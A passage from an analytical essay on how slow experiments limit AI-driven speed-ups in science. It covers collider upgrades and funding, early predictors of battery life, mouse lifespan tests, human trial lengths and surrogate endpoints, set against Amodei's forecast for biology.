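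Physicists measure the total amount of collision data in inverse femtobarns, each equivalent to about 100 trillion collisions. The LHC had produced 500 inverse femtobarns by the end of 2025, according to CERN's *About the High-Luminosity LHC*. The upgraded High-Luminosity LHC should produce more than 250 a year and up to 4,000 over its lifetime. It could make about 380 million Higgs bosons, compared with roughly 55 million so far.

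At 250 a year, the total would reach 2,000 after six years, halving today's statistical error. Halving it again would take 24 more years, but the machine is due to close in 2041. If it runs without interruption until then, the total would reach about 3,250 and the error would fall to 39% of today's.

Construction of the upgrade has been delayed. In 2014 *Experimental Summary of the Second Annual Conference on Large Hadron Collider Physics* projected that the upgraded machine would have collected 3,000 inverse femtobarns by about 2030, but it will now only start that year. CERN switched the LHC off at the end of June 2026 and plans to replace 1.2 kilometres of it during the shutdown (CERN, 2026). The latest change of plan alone moved the restart back by about a year, to June 2030. According to Mike Lamont of CERN, the shutdown began seven and a half months later than planned and will last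 about four months longer. Still, CERN developed the new magnets while the old machine was running and did much of the digging for the new galleries during an earlier shutdown, so the upgrade adds only one four-year stop in nearly twenty years of work.

More collisions reduce only the statistical error. Measurements also have *systematic errors*, for example from a badly calibrated detector, and the theoretical predictions that physicists compare with the data have errors too. *The Future of High-Energy Collider Physics* (2018) says physicists will get the full benefit of the upgrade only if systematic errors fall along with the statistical ones and they halve the theoretical errors, which often requires harder calculations. Those calculations are cognitive labour, so AI could do much of the work.

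Suppose a measurement has a statistical error of 4% and other errors of 3%, which combine to 5% (the square root of 4² + 3²). The table shows the effect of eight times the data, which is about what the upgrade is expected to provide, or of better theory and calibration.

| | Other errors stay at 3% | Thinking halves the other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Today's data | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Eight times the data | 3.3% | 2.1% |

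Ingenuity contributes more to collider physics once data have accumulated. Amodei is right that it achieves little without a machine, but he slightly understates what it can add to the data a machine produces. Some of that gain comes during collection, because the upgraded detectors will have to select the interesting events from more than five billion interactions a second, and better selection yields more useful data from the same collisions.

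### The next machine

CERN's candidate to follow the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, a new ring 91 kilometres around. Its first stage, the FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. These collisions are much cleaner than the LHC's proton collisions, so physicists could study the Higgs boson more precisely. In May 2026 CERN's Council named the FCC-ee its preferred next flagship and gave itself until 2028 to decide whether to build it (CERN, 2026).

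CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, or about $19 billion. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that construction could start in the early 2030s and data collection around 2045, about 17 years after the decision to build it. The LHC took three years less to reach first beam, but its tunnel already existed. A feasibility study for the new collider found no technical obstacle.

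Funding is less certain. CERN's budget falls several billion francs short, many member states are spending more on defence, and Germany has called the project unaffordable. Private donors have pledged 860 million euros, which CERN (2025) described as the first such gift to one of its flagship projects, but that covers only about 5% of the cost. In October, WinFuture still expected difficult negotiations (*Nachfolger des LHC*, 2026). A smaller version would save only about 15%, because digging the tunnel accounts for more than a third of the total cost. China has designed a similar collider, but the project is not in the country's 2026–30 plan. Chinese physicists would rather join CERN's project, but will seek approval for their own again if CERN has not gone ahead by 2029.

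The sum is modest by the standards of AI companies. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone, about $50 billion, would pay for more than two such colliders. Faster economic growth would make the money easier to find. But governments would still have to want a collider, and people in France and Switzerland would have a say on a tunnel under their homes.

### What a fourteen-year delay does

Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives how much construction delays slow an economy that reinvests its output. The table uses a typical delay of 14 years, roughly the time from the LHC's approval to its first beam. In the last column, every piece of equipment takes exactly 14 years to build, which is closer to how colliders are built.

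| Growth without delay | Growth if equipment arrives gradually | Growth if it all takes exactly 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 30% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 23% | 14% |

If every machine took as long to build as the LHC, an economy that could have grown at 30% a year would grow at about 9%. Very little equipment takes that long, and colliders, like telescopes, do not generate the money to build their successors. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting how fast the world economy can grow. The delay harms physics in a different way.

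If governments spend a fixed share of income on colliders, the size of a new machine depends on income when they approved it. In an economy growing at 3% a year, income is 1.5 times as high by the time the machine opens. At 10% it is 3.8 times as high, and at 30% it is 39 times as high. Physicists in the fastest-growing economy would always work with a machine far smaller than their governments could by then pay for. As with the telescopes, this is a one-off loss.

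The delay matters more when the design of one machine depends on what the last one found. The LHC took 17.6 years from approval to its main discovery, so fewer than six such rounds fit in a century. If AI and robots halved the time to first beam and everything else stayed the same, nine would fit. CERN has avoided part of this wait by planning ahead. Its physicists were considering a proton collider for LEP's tunnel in the early 1980s, before CERN had built LEP. CERN has similar plans for the 91-kilometre tunnel, where a proton collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC would replace the FCC-ee. Universe Magazine's *The world’s largest new collider* puts the proton collider's start in the 2070s.

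## Waiting for slow outcomes: battery wear and ageing

Battery engineers can get test equipment within weeks, but batteries take months or years of use to wear out. Researchers who study ageing have the same problem over much longer periods. In both fields, extra money pays for more tests at once, but each test takes as long as before.

An *early indicator* is a quick measurement that predicts a slow outcome, so researchers don't have to wait for the outcome itself. For example, the antibody response to a vaccine may predict protection against the disease. Researchers must compare an indicator with the slow outcome before they can rely on it, and the first comparison takes as long as the outcome does.

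### Why it takes months to wear out a battery

A lithium-ion battery loses capacity with use. Engineers usually define its *cycle life* as the number of times it can be charged and discharged before its capacity falls to 80% of the rated value. A cell that takes two hours to charge and two hours to discharge can complete six cycles a day, so a life of 1,000 cycles takes five and a half months to measure, and a life of 2,000 takes eleven.

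Engineers can speed up the test only by changing what it measures. Faster charging fits more cycles into a day, but it also wears a battery out in fewer cycles. Heat speeds up wear, but a chemical change that dominates at high temperatures may matter less at low ones, according to the University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026). Batteries also age when not in use. Cells of the same model can last for quite different lengths of time under the same conditions, so engineers have to test several of each design.

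### The first hundred cycles

Early capacity loss is a poor predictor of how long a battery will last, because capacity hardly changes until late in the battery's life. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) found this in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, using 124 commercial cells of one model. They charged the cells on 72 different fast schedules, discharged them all the same way and ran them until they wore out, after 150 to 2,300 cycles. At cycle 100, 81% of the cells held slightly more charge than at the start, and capacity was only weakly correlated with how long a cell would last (0.27).

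The voltage was more useful. A cell's voltage falls as it discharges, so the researchers plotted the charge each cell had delivered by the time it reached each voltage. They then subtracted the curve for cycle 10 from the curve for cycle 100. Cells lasted longer when this difference varied less across voltages. A formula based on this variation and a few other early measurements predicted the cycle life of other cells with an average error of 9.1%. Guessing the average life for every cell would have given an error of 30% or more.

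Severson and colleagues suggest a physical explanation. In these cells, the electrode that takes up lithium during charging contains more graphite than it needs. When some of the graphite stops working, the voltage shifts immediately, but the spare graphite keeps the capacity steady. Eventually too little is left, lithium metal builds up on the electrode, and the capacity drops quickly. If this is right, the voltage shift is an early sign of the process that later ruins the cell, so the indicator should work for other cells that fail this way but may not work for cells that fail differently. The data could not settle this because, as *Cycle Life Prediction for Lithium-ion Batteries* (2024) points out, every cell came from a single production batch and only the charging varied.

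### Sixteen days instead of 560

Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, used this kind of prediction to look for the best way to charge the same model of cell to 80% in ten minutes. Their 224 candidate schedules differed in how much current flowed at each stage of charging. A full test took about 40 days and their machine could test 48 cells at a time, so testing each schedule three times would have taken 672 tests in 14 batches, or about 560 days.

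The team stopped every test after 100 cycles, which took four days, and predicted the cell's life from the data. An algorithm then used the predictions to choose the next 48 tests, favouring schedules whose predicted lives were long or still uncertain. After four rounds, or 16 days, the team had a clear group of good schedules without testing 117 of the 224.

The saving came from two separable sources. The table also shows what would have happened if the team had bought enough machines to test 672 cells at once.

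| Plan | Number of tests | Time with 48 places | Time with 672 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every schedule three times, until the cells wear out | 672 | 560 days | 40 days |
| Every schedule three times, stopping after 100 cycles | 672 | 56 days | 4 days |
| Four rounds chosen by algorithm, until the cells wear out | 192 | 160 days | 160 days |
| Four rounds chosen by algorithm, stopping after 100 cycles | 192 | 16 days | 16 days |

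Early prediction made the search ten times as fast, and choosing the tests well made it 3.5 times as fast. More machines could have replaced the algorithm that chose the tests, since a laboratory with places for 672 batteries could run every test at once. But without early prediction the search would have taken at least 40 days with any number of machines, because the batteries take that long to wear out.

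Attia and colleagues then checked nine of the schedules by running five cells on each until they wore out, which took about another 40 days, more than twice as long as the search. The predictions ranked the nine schedules in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They also overestimated how long the cells would last, probably because these cells had been stored longer than the ones used to develop the formula. This error does little harm when an engineer only wants to find the best schedule, but it would matter to a company deciding how long a warranty to offer.

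The best charging schedules the search found kept the current almost constant, while most published advice was to reduce it as the battery fills. Batteries charged with the algorithm's three top-ranked schedules lasted 895 cycles on average, compared with 728 for those charged with schedules based on the published advice.

The 16 days do not include the time Severson's team spent running 41 cells until they wore out. The formula came from those cells, so the quick search could begin only after the tests had finished.

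### New kinds of battery

A company designing a new battery wants to predict the life of cells that differ from any it has tested. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (published in *Nature* in February 2026) with 123 large flat cells of eight types from the manufacturer Farasis Energy. They trained their predictor only on public data from small cylindrical cells with less than a twentieth of the capacity.

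The team fitted a physical model of a battery to the first 50 cycles of each cell they tested to estimate 14 quantities, such as how fast lithium moves through the electrodes. The predictor used these to estimate each cell's cycle life. A second model used those predictions to estimate the life of cells under untested conditions. The team sorted the 123 cells into 37 groups, tested 26 groups for 50 cycles and did not use the other 11. The average error for a group was 7.2%. By the team's estimate, the method cuts evaluation time from 1,333 days to 33 and energy use from 8.5 megawatt-hours to 0.5.

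This is impressive because the new cells also wore out differently. Most of the small cells lost capacity steadily or ever more slowly, while most of the large ones lost it steadily at first and then much faster. But the predictions were less reliable for the 11 groups without any tests, with a typical error of 142 cycles, compared with 56 for the others. Farasis, which paid for the study and employs three of the authors, had already cycled all the cells to the end of their lives during five years of development, so the researchers could check their predictions without waiting.

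*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025, final version September 2026) describes a larger attempt at a general predictor. Its database of 977 batteries is the largest so far, but 418 of its 532 combinations of battery type and conditions include only one battery. A model trained on 13 sets of lithium-ion data had an average error of 15%, which fell to 14% when the researchers retrained it for each set. Without retraining, it had large errors on sodium-ion batteries, zinc-ion batteries and large industrial lithium-ion cells. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes lower accuracy on unfamiliar chemistries and conditions as a long-standing weakness of such predictors.

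| Study | Cells with known lives used for training | Cells whose lives it predicted | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues | 41 of one model | The same model on other charging schedules | 9.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small public cells | Eight types of large cell | 7.2% for group averages |
| *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* | Lithium-ion cells from 13 datasets, plus some of each target set | The remaining cells in 12 of those datasets | 13.7% |

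The last row covers a much wider range of batteries, so its higher error does not mean the method is worse. The results suggest that predictors carry over from some lithium-ion batteries to others, sometimes without any new data, but that a new chemistry needs at least some full tests. Better analysis can get more out of old data, but it can't replace the missing records of how a new kind of battery wears out. A manufacturer can, however, run dozens of full tests at once and have those records within months or a few years.

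### Waiting for mice to die

The US Interventions Testing Program tests whether drugs slow ageing by giving them to mice and recording when the mice die. *17‐a‐estradiol late in life extends lifespan in aging UM‐HET3 male mice* explains that lifespan is a useful measure because it combines all of a drug's effects that may lead to death. If a drug protected the heart but caused tumours, a test of heart function would show a benefit, but a lifespan test might not.

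Half the mice in one of the most common laboratory strains have died by 28 to 30 months, according to *A Standardized Protocol for Mouse Longevity Studies in Preclinical Drug Development*. The remaining mice live longer, so a full test takes about three years. The programme runs each test simultaneously in laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas, and uses genetically mixed mice so that results do not depend on the peculiarities of one inbred strain. Staff check the animals every day from weaning until death, according to *Genetically heterogeneous mice exhibit a female survival advantage*.

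The programme tests new compounds each year without waiting for earlier mice to die. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that by its 2021 group the programme had tested 62 drugs, about a quarter of which had lengthened life, mostly in males. With more mice and staff, it could test hundreds of drugs a year. But a team that adjusts the dose after each result has to wait about three years per attempt, so it could have made fewer than six successive attempts in the 17 years between the programme's 2004 and 2021 groups.

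Starting with older mice shortens the test. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of both males and females even when treatment starts late. If a laboratory always kept some 20-month-old mice, it could start a test on the day somebody proposed a drug, and half the untreated animals would be dead within about ten months because they had already done most of their ageing. This works only for drugs that act late in life, and some drugs' effects vary with age. *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* reanalysed the programme's data without assuming that a drug cuts the risk of death by the same proportion at every age, and identified five more drugs that may slow ageing.

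### How long a trial in people would take

People live about thirty times as long as mice. If researchers gave a drug to 20-year-olds and waited until half of them had died, the trial would take about 60 years. Researchers can finish sooner by enrolling older people and counting deaths, as vaccine trials count infections.

The table shows how long a trial with 10,000 people would take to collect enough deaths for a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect. Half the participants get the drug and half get a placebo. I assume that 2% of 70-year-olds and 0.4% of 50-year-olds die each year, that the risk rises by 9% with each year of age, and that the drug starts working immediately.

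| Reduction in the risk of death | Deaths needed | Time with 70-year-olds | Time with 50-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | 13 years | 29 years |
| 20% | 840 | 4 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 90 | 7 months | 2.6 years |

If a drug had a strong effect on old people, a trial could therefore detect it quickly. More volunteers also shorten trials. With 100,000 people aged 70, a trial would record enough deaths in under six months to detect a drug that cuts deaths by 20%. But a drug that slows the build-up of damage in the body may do little in the first six months, however many volunteers there are. A treatment that has to begin at 50 to protect people at 80 would need a trial of about thirty years, unless researchers had a reliable early indicator of its effect.

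### Biological age and extra heartbeats

Researchers have developed many measures of *biological age*, which are meant to show how far a person's body has aged, regardless of their calendar age. The best known are epigenetic clocks, formulas based on chemical tags on DNA that change as people get older. Researchers fitted the first clocks to people's calendar age and some later ones to how long people went on to live. These later clocks predict deaths better. Among people of the same age, those with higher scores tend to die sooner.

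That makes them useful for identifying people at risk, but a drug trial also needs evidence that a treatment which lowers the score lengthens life. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the United States showed that improving a marker of risk does not guarantee longer life. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and many survivors have extra heartbeats that can turn into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore looked likely to save lives (*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out this reasoning).

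The trial began in 1987. It included 1,498 people who had had a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour (*Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*). They received flecainide, encainide or a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989, when they saw the early results. They then tested a third drug and stopped that trial in 1992, again because more patients were dying on the drug (*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*).

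Patients on the drugs did not have more heart attacks or rhythm disturbances, but they died from them more often. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not repair the damaged heart muscle, and the drugs added a danger of their own. If the trial had measured only heartbeats, the drugs would have appeared to work.

*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that after the trial, doctors avoided such drugs in nearly all patients with damaged hearts, including groups the trial never studied. Few of the trial's patients had had their blocked arteries reopened, which is routine today. Whether an indicator passes or fails a check against the full outcome, the result applies only to the drugs and patients tested.

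Some indicators, such as blood pressure, have passed many checks. Several kinds of drug that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. Medical researchers commonly use such indicators, called surrogate endpoints, in early trials to decide which treatments to test in larger trials that measure survival. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes this practice for cardiac arrest.

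Measures of biological age are not yet a reliable substitute for waiting to see how people age. In the American CALERIE trial, healthy adults cut their calories for two years. By one measure they aged 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no significant change. The participants were mostly middle-aged, so it will take decades to learn which was right.

### Screening with an unreliable indicator

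An indicator can save a lot of work before anyone has proved it reliable. Mice are a good place to start, because the Interventions Testing Program has already found which of its 62 drugs lengthen their lives. Researchers could give the same drugs to new mice for a few months and see whether a proposed indicator picks out the 15 or so that worked.

Suppose an indicator correctly flags 80% of the drugs that work and wrongly flags 20% of those that don't. If a quarter of 1,000 candidates work, it would flag 350, including 200 that work. The success rate in the full tests would rise from 25% to 57%, and the laboratory would need about a third as many mice.

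The result is worse when good drugs are rare. If AI proposed 1,000 compounds and only 20 worked, the same indicator would flag 212, of which only 16 would work. The other 196 would change the indicator without lengthening life. This is one reason Amodei thinks ageing research may most need a measure of ageing that nobody can "Goodhart", which means improving the score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The harder people or AI systems search for compounds that lower a score, the more of these false successes they will find.

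Even so, screening would cut the number of full tests by almost 80%, but it would not make the remaining tests any faster. To save time as well, researchers have to act on the indicator before the full result is in, for example by designing the next drug based on the last one's score.

### What a check costs

How much time an indicator saves depends on the length of the full test. Suppose a team needs ten rounds, each building on the one before. With a full test in every round, the project takes as long as ten full tests. With an indicator, it takes ten short rounds and one full test of the final product. If that test shows that the indicator was misleading, the team has to find a better one and start again, which doubles the time.

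The battery row uses the times from Attia and colleagues. For the other rows, I assume that an indicator takes three months in mice and six months in people, and that the drug cuts people's risk of death by 20%.

| | One full test | Ten rounds of full tests | Ten rounds with an indicator and one full test | The same, if the first indicator fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-charged batteries | 40 days | 400 days | 80 days | 160 days |
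| Mice, treated from youth | 3 years | 30 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| People, treated from 70 | 4 years | 40 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| People, treated from 50 | 13 years | 130 years | 18 years | 36 years |

An indicator saves a lot of time in every case, but a battery engineer can be wrong several times, because each failure produces new data within weeks that will improve the next formula. Researchers studying human ageing might get one or two attempts in a career. Ordinary batteries fall in between, since Zhang and colleagues estimated that conventional evaluation of their 123 cells would take nearly four years.

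Drugs may also need more checks than batteries do. An indicator that works for one kind of drug can mislead about another, because each kind has its own side effects. Battery researchers also have to collect new data for each new chemistry, but they can get it by buying and testing cells.

Medical researchers can avoid some of the wait by using what was collected in the past, as the battery researchers did. Some studies have kept blood samples for decades, so anybody who invents a new ageing clock can apply it to those samples and compare its readings with who later died. If the samples come from an old drug trial, the comparison can also show whether the treatment changed both the clock's readings and the death rate. AI could do such analyses quickly. But they cover only the treatments that people received at the time, so researchers can learn little from them about a new kind of drug.

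Money can help too, because the full tests can start before the search ends. A team could start a large trial of the first promising drug and keep improving the drug while the trial runs. For 50-year-olds, the result would arrive after about 13 years instead of 18. It would show whether the indicator worked for that drug, and regulators would then have to decide how far to trust the indicator for the improved versions.

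### Amodei's forecast for biology

These delays bear on Amodei's prediction that AI will fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The prediction rests mostly on faster discovery. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year and often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. One argument is that the same few people make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that many could have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

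Amodei expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than they seem, because much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. The table of trial lengths supports this, since a drug that halves the risk of death among 70-year-olds needs a seven-month trial and one that cuts it by 10% needs a 13-year trial. Amodei thinks good drugs could go through the whole process in about a year. For infections and many cancers, where effects can show up within months, that seems possible if AI finds drugs much better than today's.

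The claim is harder to test for ageing. Amodei's list of what the compressed century might bring includes a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. If an 80-year-old started taking a successful drug in 2035, that person would turn 150 in 2105. Until then, the evidence could only come from falling death rates and indicators. Falling death rates would be convincing if the drug had a strong effect in old people, but they would not show whether the benefit lasted seventy years.

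In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress because of human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, considers the speed of experiments probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Without an experiment, nobody can reliably predict even whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium. McCarty also points out that diseases such as Alzheimer's develop over several decades, and ageing over a whole life. Troubleshooting adds further delay, as when one London laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had spoiled its experiment.

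Other readers thought Amodei too cautious. They asked how anybody could be confident that a given wait can't be shortened or avoided, when AI might apply far more thought to it than humanity has ever given to any subject. The fast-charged batteries lend this objection some support, since 40 days seemed to be the shortest possible test until researchers looked at the voltage curves. McCarty, who stresses the limits, also describes one that may be avoidable, since a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides about twice as fast as *E. coli*.

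However, the argument works better for finding a shortcut than for relying on one. Even if an AI discovered an indicator of ageing next year that was accurate for every drug, doctors would still have to decide whether to give a drug to healthy 50-year-olds for thirty years based on it. They could reasonably do so sooner for a drug that had already lowered death rates among 80-year-olds, because part of the full outcome would be known. For a drug that works only if people start young, they would have to trust the indicator or wait. Starting long trials now with the best available drugs, and storing blood samples along the way, would shorten that wait.
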